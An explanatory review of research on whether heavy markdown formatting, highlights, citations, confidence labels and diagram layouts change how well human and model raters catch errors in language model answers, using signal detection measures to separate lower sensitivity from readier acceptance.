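# Does heavy formatting in language model answers hide errors from human and model raters?

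## What it means for formatting to hide an error, and how to test it

Language models usually answer long questions with headings, bullet points, bold phrases and sometimes tables. People and other models judge these answers, and developers use the judgments to compare models and train new ones. If the formatting makes a false statement harder to notice, or makes raters more willing to let it pass, this process will favour wrong answers that look good. Researchers have tested parts of this concern, but their results are easy to misread because several different effects can each lead a rater to approve a bad answer.

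Most of the layout comes from markdown, a way of marking up text with ordinary characters. Number signs at the start of a line make a heading, double asterisks around a phrase make it bold, and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet. *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model writes only these characters and the chat window turns them into visible structure. *Markdown formatting* covers headings, bullet points, numbered lists, bold text and tables made this way. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) documents chat models' recognisable habits in using it.

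### Who or what rates an answer

A *rater* is any person or model that scores an answer or chooses between answers. Human raters are usually called annotators, and for the most popular models they are now mostly professionals, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An annotator typically reads a question with two answers and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong, so the preferred one may only be the better of two wrong answers.

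Models can also rate answers. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Developers train a *reward model* on human or model preferences to give each answer to a question a single numerical score, with higher scores for the kind of answer that raters preferred. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%.

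*Preference training* means training a language model to produce answers that raters or a reward model prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to earn higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences. Either way, the language model learns whatever the raters rewarded, including things they did not mean to reward.

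### Format preference, masking and outweighing

Suppose someone asks what the crew of Apollo 11 did. The answer below contains a *planted error*, a mistake that researchers add on purpose so that they know where it is.

> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the surface, while Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit. The crew brought back about 21.5 kilograms of rock and soil and splashed down in the Pacific on 24 July.

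In fact Aldrin walked on the Moon and Collins stayed in orbit. The same answer, with the same error, looks like this in markdown formatting:

> #### Landing
> - Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on **20 July 1969**.
>
> #### Crew
> - **Neil Armstrong** and **Michael Collins** walked on the surface.
> - **Buzz Aldrin** stayed in orbit.
>
> #### Return
> - The crew brought back about **21.5 kilograms** of rock and soil.
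> - They splashed down in the Pacific on **24 July**.

A rater who sees these two versions side by side and picks the bulleted one shows a *format preference*, which means choosing the formatted version when the content is the same. Both versions have the crew wrong, so the choice doesn't show whether the rater noticed the error. For reward models, *SteerRM* (2026) defines the corresponding gap as the score of the markdown version minus the score of a plain version with matched content. A positive gap shows a preference for formatting, but it doesn't show that the model failed to detect an error.

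*Masking* means that formatting makes a rater less able to notice an error. For example, a rater notices the error about Collins in the paragraph and judges the answer wrong, but misses it in the bullets because they skim the bold names, find the three astronauts they expect and judge the answer correct. Judging a wrong answer to be correct is a *false acceptance*.

*Outweighing* is easiest to see when a rater compares the bulleted version, which contains the error, with a plain paragraph that has the crew right. The rater notices the swapped names and could point them out if asked, but still picks the bulleted version because its layout counts for more than one mistake.

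The right remedy depends on whether raters missed the error or saw it and let the formatting outweigh it. Telling raters to put accuracy first might solve the second problem, but it would do little for a rater who never saw the error. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a similar problem in factory inspection. Inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they have become less willing to report a fault. A remedy for that reluctance would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

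### What a choice between two answers leaves open

Much of the data on formatting consists of choices, and a rater who chooses a formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one may have missed the error because of the formatting (masking) or noticed it but given the formatting more weight (outweighing). Suppose formatting adds 1.5 points to the wrong answer's score and the rater subtracts 1.0 for the error. The wrong answer then leads by 0.5, and under the Bradley–Terry rule the rater picks it about 62% of the time because the formatting outweighs the error. If the formatting instead adds only 0.5 but masks the error, the rater subtracts nothing, and the lead and the rate are the same as before. Collecting thousands more choices of the same kind would only make the 62% estimate more precise.

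In a forced-choice task in psychology, a subject must say which of several items is the target. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the share of correct choices measures the subject's ability to tell the items apart, provided that the subject does not favour any of the alternatives beforehand. A rater who likes bullet points violates this condition whenever only one answer has them.

A better test uses pairs in which both answers have the same format. Researchers could ask raters to pick the correct answer when both are in prose and when both are in markdown, then compare the success rates. This would show whether markdown makes raters worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but not how often they accept a wrong answer shown alone, which is how most users see one.

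### The full test

Researchers can directly test whether heavy formatting hides errors by taking a correct and an incorrect version of the same answer, presenting each with heavy and with plain formatting, and asking raters whether the answer is correct.

| | Correct version | Version with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Share accepted: H in prose | Share accepted: F in prose |
| Markdown formatting | Share accepted: H in markdown | Share accepted: F in markdown |

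For each question, researchers write a correct answer and a wrong version that changes one fact or one step of reasoning, then present each in plain paragraphs and with heavy formatting. Each rater should judge only one of the four versions, chosen at random, because someone who has just read a correct paragraph about Apollo 11, for example, will spot the changed fact in the bulleted version. Researchers have to ask raters about correctness, because a rater asked "Which answer is better?" can reasonably consider layout too.

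This is the full test because it varies formatting, keeps errors fixed, and measures detection. It needs the correct versions too, even though the worry is about wrong answers and dropping the correct ones would save money. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a rater has become worse at spotting errors in formatted text or has started to accept nearly everything formatted, right or wrong.

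### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each answer leaves the rater with some impression of how right it looks. Correct answers look more right on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The rater accepts an answer when the impression passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. In the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov give, with H as the share of correct answers accepted and F as the share of wrong answers accepted,

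d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the rater cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. A c of zero means no leaning either way, and lower values mean readier acceptance. The same formulas apply whether the rater is a person or a program, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when language models act.

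A hypothetical experiment shows how the measures work. Raters judge 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in prose, then an equivalent set in markdown. In each of three imagined outcomes for markdown, raters accept 31 wrong answers, up from 16 in prose.

| Invented outcome | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% |
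| Markdown: only the criterion moves | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 | 81% |
| Markdown: only sensitivity falls | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 69% |
| Markdown: errors missed, correct answers judged as before | 84 | 31 | 1.49 | −0.25 | 76.5% |

When only the criterion moves, raters accept more answers, both correct and wrong, but distinguish between them just as well as before. (The small change in d′ comes from rounding to whole answers.) The formatting acts like a bonus added to each answer, which is how outweighing would appear in a yes-or-no test. When only sensitivity falls, raters accept more wrong answers and reject more correct ones, as if the formatting had made the two harder to tell apart. The last row is probably the most likely form of masking, since a correct answer contains no error to overlook. Both d′ and c change in that row, so a lower c does not rule out masking. There are 31 false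 acceptances in each of these cases, so counting only those would not distinguish them.

A recent experiment meets two of the three conditions of the full test. It held errors fixed and measured detection, but it varied explanations instead of formatting. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models questions about images, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the accompanying explanation. With a plausible explanation attached, the judges' average rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, and their rate of rejecting correct answers fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. The criterion moved toward acceptance by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the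 extra correct answers accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones, so Cai and colleagues advise reporting verdicts on correct and wrong answers separately.

The criterion, c, can shift even when raters' standards stay the same. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated observers of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outward. The observers kept the same internal threshold and only the apparent length of the lines changed, yet the effect appeared in c and left d′ unchanged. Likewise, a lower c for formatted answers could mean that raters have relaxed their standards, or that formatted answers look truer to them, whether correct or wrong. Asking raters to mark the mistake would help, since a rater who marks the swapped astronauts and still accepts the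 answer has seen the error.

d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions of correct and wrong answers both follow bell curves of equal spread. Graded confidence ratings can test this assumption, but yes-or-no verdicts cannot. Small experiments can also produce shares of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, so a judge who accepts none of 20 wrong answers gets an F of 0.5/21, or about 0.02. Some papers, such as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with people who check AI-assisted work, count a caught error as the hit instead of an accepted correct answer. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

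### Confounds

Formatted answers tend to be longer, and reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of their helpfulness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore measures length bias and bold-text bias separately, by counting characters and double asterisks. An experiment on formatting needs either versions of equal length or a control that adds text without adding structure. Cai and colleagues included such a control, using generic explanations unrelated to the particular answer, and these moved the judges slightly toward rejection. This suggests that extra text alone did not cause the increase in acceptance they found.

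Reformatting can also change the content. Researchers commonly use a language model to reformat answers, and the model may drop a qualification, add a detail or correct the planted error. Chen and colleagues asked the model to keep the content the same only "if possible". The content also changed in the Apollo 11 example. The bulleted version gained three headings and lost the "while" that contrasted the two roles, and that contrast may be what makes a reader think about who stayed in orbit. Researchers have to compare the versions line by line before attributing a difference in verdicts to layout.

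Readability is harder to deal with, because formatting does improve it. Chen and colleagues argue that clear structure and emphasis make a text easier to understand, and Lambert defends style as central to the value of preference training. Raters may therefore be reasonable to prefer the formatted version. One check is whether people share a model's preference. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators chose the markdown version in 57% of 60 verdicts, while four of five LLM judges chose it almost every time on the same pairs. The human figure is too imprecise to distinguish from an even split, but it is far below the rate for those four judges.

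Readability could also improve detection. A list that gives each claim its own line may prompt readers to check the claims one by one, which would raise d′. But the same list could make a faulty inference harder to see by removing the links between its steps. If formatting made wrong names easier to detect and broken arguments harder, an experiment that pooled the two might find no change in sensitivity, so experimenters should average the results separately for each kind of planted error.

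## Highlighted facts: people accepted more wrong answers

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, showed people correct and wrong answers, with and without coloured highlights, and asked whether each answer was correct. With highlights, people accepted about 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28% without. The experiment covers all four cells of the full test, but it uses colour instead of markdown as the heavy format, and the models' own mistakes instead of planted errors.

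HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought. A chain of thought is a model's written, step-by-step reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues prompt the model to first repeat the question with tags around the facts it needs, then put matching tags around those facts wherever they come up in its reasoning. A short program turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a coloured fact in the answer back to the question. The researchers expected the colours to make checking faster and more accurate.

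### The user study

The questions came from GSM-Symbolic, a public collection of arithmetic word problems, and DROP, a public collection of passages with questions that often require counting or addition. The researchers took 30 correct and 30 wrong highlighted answers from each collection, 120 in all, and deleted the tags to make a plain version of each answer. Both versions have the same words in the same order, which rules out the differences in length and content that confound most experiments on formatting.

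Sixty-three people were randomly assigned to judge either 10 highlighted answers or 10 plain ones. They had at most two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The problem or passage was on the screen with the answer, so checking took attention and some mental arithmetic but little outside knowledge.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
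| Correct answers accepted | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.79% | 45.17% |
| Average time per answer | 62.38 s | 47.26 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.11 | −0.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the group averages, using the formulas for d′ and c given earlier. These values can differ from the average of each person's own d′ and c, which would have to be calculated from the individual verdicts.

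With half the answers wrong, highlights lowered the share of correct verdicts from 75.5% to 69.7%. False acceptances rose by 17 percentage points, mostly because people became more willing to accept answers. If only this willingness (the criterion) had changed and sensitivity had stayed at 1.39, people would have accepted about 40% of the wrong answers. The change in criterion therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 17 points, and lower sensitivity for the other 5.

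### How certain the numbers are

Nguyen and colleagues print a standard deviation beside each accuracy, between 20 and 30 percentage points. These are too small to describe single yes-or-no verdicts (verdicts that are right 55% of the time have a standard deviation of about 50 points), so they probably describe the spread across participants. Assume that they do, and that the two groups were of equal size, with 31 or 32 people each. The standard error of the drop on wrong answers is then

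√[(30.13² + 21.99²) / 31.5] ≈ 6.6 points

and the drop of 17.38 points is about 2.6 standard errors. A 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 30 points, so the direction is fairly secure and the size is not. The gain of 5.66 points on correct answers has a standard error of about 6.2 points, which makes it only 0.9 standard errors. It could easily be zero.

The published averages fit a shift in the criterion better than masking, but telling the two apart depends on the gain on correct answers, which is the least certain number in the study. If highlights did nothing for correct answers and only led people to overlook errors, the true pattern would be masking, with both d′ and c lower. On the same assumptions, and treating a person's scores on correct and wrong answers as independent, the shift in c is about 2.3 standard errors and the fall in d′ about 0.9.

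The scoring of slow replies also complicates the result. When a participant ran out of time, the researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect", reasoning that someone who could not verify an answer in two minutes had little confidence in it. People without highlights were slower and presumably ran out of time more often. Each timeout would have counted in their favour when the answer was wrong and against them when it was correct, which is the same pattern as the apparent effect of highlights.

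Timeouts probably account for some of the effect, but not all of it. For a rough estimate, suppose that nobody with highlights ran out of time and that the plain group would otherwise have judged as the highlighted group did. Timeouts on 7% of the correct answers in the plain group would then explain the whole difference on those answers, but explaining the difference on wrong answers would take timeouts on about 38% of them. That seems high, because highlighting would have had to remove nearly all timeouts, although the average times do not rule it out. Recomputing the scores without the timed-out replies would show how much of the effect remains.

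The researchers also dropped replies that took less than five seconds, because some participants had clicked at random to finish sooner. That left at most about 630 verdicts on 60 wrong and 60 correct answers. Wrong answers with different kinds of errors might give a noticeably different result.

Participants with highlights took 24% less time. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a benefit, but these participants also accepted more wrong answers, even though they had more than a minute left on the average answer. The colour may have helped them find the relevant figures quickly, or it may have led them to stop looking. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

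### When highlights raise total accuracy

Most answers from a good model are correct, so a balanced pool gives too much weight to the harm. Let p be the share of answers that the model gets right. Highlights add 5.66 points to people's accuracy on that share and take 17.38 points off it on the rest, so they raise total accuracy only if

5.66p > 17.38(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 17.38 / 23.04, or about 75%.

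In a similar calculation, Nguyen and colleagues combine the participants' average scores with each model's measured accuracy on 17 collections of questions. They estimate that highlights would raise people's total accuracy by 3.33 points on average. The models got at least 80% of the questions right in most of these collections. For SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations, the researchers estimate that highlights would lower people's accuracy by 2.17 points on average. Their formula implies that the models with highlights got between about 59% and 72% of those questions right, which is below the break-even point.

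The 3.33 points depend on the assumption that people would do as well on logic puzzles and spatial questions as they did on the two collections in the user study. They also depend on the uncertain gain for correct answers. If that gain is really zero, highlights don't help people judge better at any level of model accuracy.

Total accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a model gave 1,000 answers and 900 were correct, people without highlights would reject about 191 correct answers and accept 28 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject about 140 correct answers and accept 45 wrong ones. They would make fewer mistakes overall, but the share of errors among the answers they accept would rise from 3.8% to 5.6%. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times the harm of rejecting a correct one, highlights do more harm than good even for this model. Wrong answers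 to medical or legal questions seem likely to be that harmful.

### The errors that people accepted

Nguyen and colleagues give examples of wrong answers that participants accepted when the answers had highlights. In one arithmetic problem, Arash has ¥90 towards a music festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The question is how much money is still missing. The model highlighted the right facts and worked out that the club would pay ¥84, but then subtracted only the ¥90 from the cost and answered ¥330. The correct answer is ¥246. In another problem, the model had the right figures but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

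In both cases the highlighted material was accurate, but the model used it incorrectly. A participant who checked the coloured figures against the question would have found a match and might have stopped checking.

The model made a different kind of error on a reading question from DROP, which asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage describes three, the last of them in a separate sentence about the end of the game. The model highlighted two and answered "two". The colour may have drawn people's attention to the kicks the model counted and away from the one it missed, which would be masking in the strict sense.

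These cases suggest how highlights could mislead people, but they do not show that highlights caused the mistakes. The researchers chose these cases from the highlighted group, and people who read the plain versions may have accepted the same answers. Comparing how often each group accepted each answer would help, although with 63 participants, each version of an answer got only two or three verdicts.

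LLM judges showed no such consistent effect. Nguyen and colleagues gave six models 500 answers, half of them wrong, with or without the tags, and asked whether each answer was correct. On wrong answers in text form, the tags raised Llama 3.2 90B's accuracy by 12.4 points and lowered another judge's by 7.2. Screenshots with coloured highlights also gave mixed results. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they are a reason not to assume that what sways people will sway models in the same way.

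### What readers take a highlight to mean

The coloured highlights in this study marked phrases that came from the question, and matching colours showed where each phrase appeared there. Bullets and headings don't link an answer to its source, and this difference could explain the whole result. People may have accepted more answers because the answers seemed to come with evidence, not because they looked more polished. Bold text is the nearest markdown equivalent, since it also picks out names and figures, but it does not point to a source.

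In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they had chosen whether to check, so they may have been warier from the start.

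A similar control would be useful for highlights. If colouring arbitrary phrases raised false acceptances as much as colouring the relevant facts, emphasis alone would be enough to explain the increase, and the result would be more relevant to bold text. Nguyen and colleagues found that misplaced tags lowered models' question-answering accuracy by about two points compared with properly placed tags, but their human participants saw only tags that the model had tried to place correctly.

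Colour can also help people find errors if it marks where they are. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a language model to compare vehicles, and in one task the model's figure for a large SUV's cargo space was far too low. Colouring the figures in which the model had low confidence more than doubled the share of people who got that task right. On routine tasks, where the model was mostly reliable, the colour made little difference.

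In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), ninety people rated ten claims about visits to an online shop, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw the steps of the analysis behind each claim, with discrepancies marked in red. Compared with people who saw no explanation, this group rated the correct claims higher (2.79 against 1.11) and the wrong ones much lower (−2.17 against 1.63). In signal detection terms, the marked explanations increased sensitivity (how well people told correct claims from wrong ones), whereas the highlights in HoT mainly shifted the criterion (how readily people accepted an answer).

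But the red marks had already identified the errors, so participants only had to believe them. Marking errors is different from showing where facts came from, and a model that could reliably mark its own errors would presumably make fewer of them. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns that when only the doubtful parts are marked, readers may assume the rest has been checked. The method is weakest where the model repeats the same false claim every time it is asked, and those phrases would stay unmarked.

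### Labels that vouch for an answer

A much larger experiment tested labels attached to the answer as a whole. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults who regularly use AI a screenshot of one chatbot exchange. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either correct or contained planted errors. For example, the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw no label, and others saw the chatbot's stated confidence, source icons or both. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

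Participants looked at the exchange for at least 30 seconds and then rated it. They trusted correct answers only 0.084 standard deviations more than wrong ones. This measure, usually written d, resembles d′ but comes from ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The gap in perceived accuracy was also small, at 0.161. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher accuracy rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55% of the time. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the gap in trust rose to 1.935, which shows that participants cared a great deal about accuracy but had hardly been able to detect it.

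Confidence labels affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did. On a five-point scale, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 among people who saw a high-confidence label and 3.62 among people who saw a low-confidence one. In the same groups, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. Warren and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether the answer was correct, so a high-confidence label made wrong answers look better along with right ones. This resembles a shift in the criterion. However, the effect is small, and it is a difference between high-confidence and low-confidence labels; no type of label differed significantly in perceived accuracy from showing no label.

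Such a label might discourage checking by leading users to think the system has already done it. In the researchers' interviews with eight chatbot users, one participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Readers of a HoT answer could draw the same conclusion from the matching colours, although Nguyen and colleagues did not ask them whether they did.

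This experiment is further from the full test than HoT because it varied labels and asked for ratings instead of verdicts. Its participants also had less chance of spotting the errors. Someone who does not know the usual dose of labetalol cannot find a mistake in it by reading carefully, and nothing in the task gave people a reason to look it up. The HoT participants had the evidence in front of them and knew they had to catch wrong answers, which probably explains much of their higher sensitivity. An experiment on masking needs a task like HoT's, because formatting cannot hide an error that readers would also miss in plain text.

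## Step-by-step and diagram layouts: people found more errors

Layout can also help people catch mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who read the solutions as plain sequential text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for students who saw the same reasoning as a diagram. The experiment used the same planted errors in each layout and measured how often students caught them, as the full test requires. However, the layouts were interactive web pages rather than markdown, and only one solution in ten was correct.

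### One solution in four layouts

The problems came from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems. The wrong solutions contained nine types of planted error, including arithmetic slips, missing steps, contradictory steps, wrong operators and faulty unit conversions. Every solution had four to seven steps.

To keep the reasoning the same across layouts, the researchers first had a language model rewrite each problem and solution with tags around the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables. Another tag marked the faulty step. A model then combined this tagged version with a template for each layout. Using the same tagged version makes it less likely that an error was missing from some layouts, although a model could still have changed a detail when writing each page.

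The plain layout showed the problem, the whole solution as text and the final answer. The highlighted layout kept the text but showed it one step at a time, with key figures in colour and buttons for moving back and forth. In the code-like layout, each step was a line of pseudo-code that defined or updated a named variable, and readers could step through the lines as programmers do when debugging. The diagram had boxes for the given figures, the intermediate values and the result, joined by lines that represented the operations. These three interactive layouts also placed the problem beside the solution, summarised its key figures and gave each variable one colour throughout.

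Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one layout. Every student judged ten solutions without a time limit. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error. Students who said a solution was wrong also had to name the faulty step.

| | Plain text | Highlighted steps | Code-like | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
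| Faulty step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

All three interactive layouts beat plain text on both accuracy measures after a correction for multiple comparisons, though the result for highlighted steps was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.047 for verdicts). The three did not differ significantly from one another. No two layouts differed significantly in time, so the study provides no evidence that any of them makes checking faster.

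### An error in the published statistics

Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, for locating the faulty step and for time. Someone probably copied one result into the other two places, because H measures how far the groups' rankings differ, and three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimals. The result is especially implausible for time, where the largest gap between layouts was about 7 seconds and the standard deviations were around 40.

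The comparisons between pairs of layouts matter more, and those for verdicts look sound. They use the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every student in one group with every student in the other and counts how often each group's student scores higher. The reported effect sizes should equal 1 − 2U/(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Solving for the group sizes from the published values gives about 30 to 32 students each, which fits 125 students in four groups. For the diagram, the effect size of 0.51 means a randomly chosen student in that group would outscore a randomly chosen student in the plain-text group about three times in four, counting ties as half.

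One of the tests on locating the faulty step has a U of 300.8, but U must be a multiple of 0.5 because each comparison counts as 0, ½ or 1. The averages may still be correct, but these tests are worth recomputing from the raw data.

### Nine wrong solutions in ten

A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any layout. A layout could therefore have raised scores merely by making students more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the solutions were incorrect and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire the students.

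The averages still put limits on what happened. With H and F again as the shares of correct and wrong solutions accepted,

share of right verdicts = 0.1 × H + 0.9 × (1 − F)

For any value of H, F must be between 18% and 29% for plain text and between 5% and 16% for the diagram. These ranges do not overlap, so the diagram group made fewer false acceptances on average, regardless of how it judged the correct solutions.

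This doesn't show that the students became better at telling right from wrong. Suppose students with plain text accepted 90% of the correct solutions and 28% of the wrong ones. If the diagram only made them stricter and left their sensitivity (d′) unchanged, they could reach 85.6% by accepting 77% of the correct solutions and 13.5% of the wrong ones. Each layout had about 31 students, who each saw one correct solution, so the difference between 90% and 77% is about four students, and the experiment is too small to rule out that the diagram only made them stricter.

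Locating the faulty step is better evidence, because general suspicion doesn't tell a student which step is wrong. If this score counts all nine wrong solutions, the diagram group rejected at most 25 percentage points more of them than the plain-text group did. A blind guess among four or more steps is right at most a quarter of the time, so guessing could explain up to about 6 of the 19 points gained. Some plain-text students may also have suspected the right step, but not strongly enough to reject the solution, and a stricter standard for accepting solutions would have raised their scores. Even so, the diagram probably did help students find errors.

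### What else the layouts changed

The diagram differed from plain text in many ways. The highlighted layout had the same side-by-side view, summary, colours and controls as the diagram but kept the solution as text. On verdicts, people scored 7.1 points higher with the highlighted layout than with plain text, and another 5.0 points higher with the diagram. For locating the faulty step, the gains were 13.2 and 5.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came with the shared features, and the additional gain with the diagram could be due to chance.

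Some of those features would help a reader check any answer. A list of the problem's key figures lets students spot a miscopied number without rereading the problem, and showing one step at a time makes it harder to skim. Colour seems a less likely cause, because Zhou and colleagues took the idea from the highlighting that led participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study to accept more wrong answers. The cleanest test would be to give the plain text the same summary and controls.

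### Showing what each step depends on

There is still a good reason to expect a diagram to expose errors that formatted text leaves hidden. One of the problems in the study describes a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for the area in square feet. Here is an invented wrong solution in markdown formatting:

> - **Width:** 10 tiles × 6 inches = 60 inches = **5 feet**
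> - **Length:** 20 tiles × 6 inches = 120 inches = **10 feet**
> - **Area:** 5 × 20 = **100 square feet**

The arithmetic in every line is right, but the last line multiplies the width by the number of tiles instead of the length in feet. The correct area is 50 square feet. To notice the mistake, a reader has to remember where the 20 came from. In a diagram, a line would connect "20 tiles" to the area, and no line would leave the "10 feet" box. The code-like layout would also make the mistake easier to see, since the last line would read something like "area = width in feet × tiles along length".

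The layouts differ in whether they show which steps depend on which. A writer can add the bullets and bold text to a finished solution without working this out. To draw the lines in the diagram or name the variables in the code, the writer has to decide it for every step, and a reader can then check each decision. Ordinary markdown mostly doesn't show these dependencies. Nested bullets can place reasons under the conclusion they support, but they have no natural way to show that one fact supports two conclusions. A writer can still state the connections in words, for instance by adding a table column that lists which earlier results each step uses.

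This kind of structure should help most with errors in the links between steps. It does little for an isolated false fact, such as a wrong date, because nothing else in the answer conflicts with it. If Zhou and colleagues' result comes from making these links visible, the gains should be larger for missing or contradictory steps than for simple arithmetic mistakes. They found no significant difference between layouts for any single type of error, but each student saw only one example of each type. That left about 31 verdicts per layout for each type, so even a 12-point gap would be about as large as its standard error.

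Four of the nine experienced users surveyed in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) said they could not trace conclusions in long model reasoning back to their premises. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that draws lines from each step to the steps it relies on. A mathematics student using the tool started from the wrong answer to a 97-step calculation and followed the lines back to the cause. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands digit but never subtracted it.

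ReasonDiag's user results do not show how much the lines help. Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, but the study had no plain-text comparison group and did not report how well people detected errors. The tool also marked suspected errors in red, so users may have found errors by checking those marks instead of following the reasoning. In a separate test, the tool's detector found 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

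### An argument map against markdown

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a diagram with ordinary markdown more directly. A model laid out the reasoning behind its answer as an argument map, in which coloured lines show which statements support or count against others. The text version was made from the same map, with headings for the main conclusions and bullet points for the reasons. Each of the 204 participants saw only one format. They answered 15 questions, and after each one they read the model's reasoning and could change their answer. The model was wrong on five of the 15.

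Some participants were given verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. Those who saw the map followed the model's wrong answers 14.4 percentage points less often than those who saw markdown. The difference was 19.9 points on hard questions, but the map gave no benefit on easy ones. The markdown already grouped reasons under their conclusions, so the result suggests that this grouping is less effective than a full map.

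Right and wrong answers were more evenly balanced than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which makes it easier to tell whether people became more suspicious of all answers. Four of the ten hard questions came with wrong answers, so a 19.9-point improvement on those alone would have raised appropriate decisions on hard questions by about 8 percentage points. The rise was only 5.7 points, which implies that people with the map also rejected more of the correct answers, by about 4 points. A large gain on wrong answers and a small loss on correct ones fits better detection. Greater readiness to reject any answer could produce a similar pattern if people without the map accepted nearly all the correct answers.

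On visual puzzles, where people had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes, the map made judgement worse. People rejected correct answers 18.6 points more often, and the map had no significant effect on how often they followed wrong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the map gave people a false sense of understanding. Confusion would explain the extra rejections at least as well, since people had to match abstract statements in the map to shapes in a separate picture. Showing the links between statements helped only when people could check the statements themselves.

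On both kinds of puzzle, participants were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the less accurate format. On verbal puzzles, the map led to better decisions than markdown, but people who used it were less satisfied, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale, and found the task more demanding. On visual puzzles, they were more satisfied with the map, even though it led to worse decisions.

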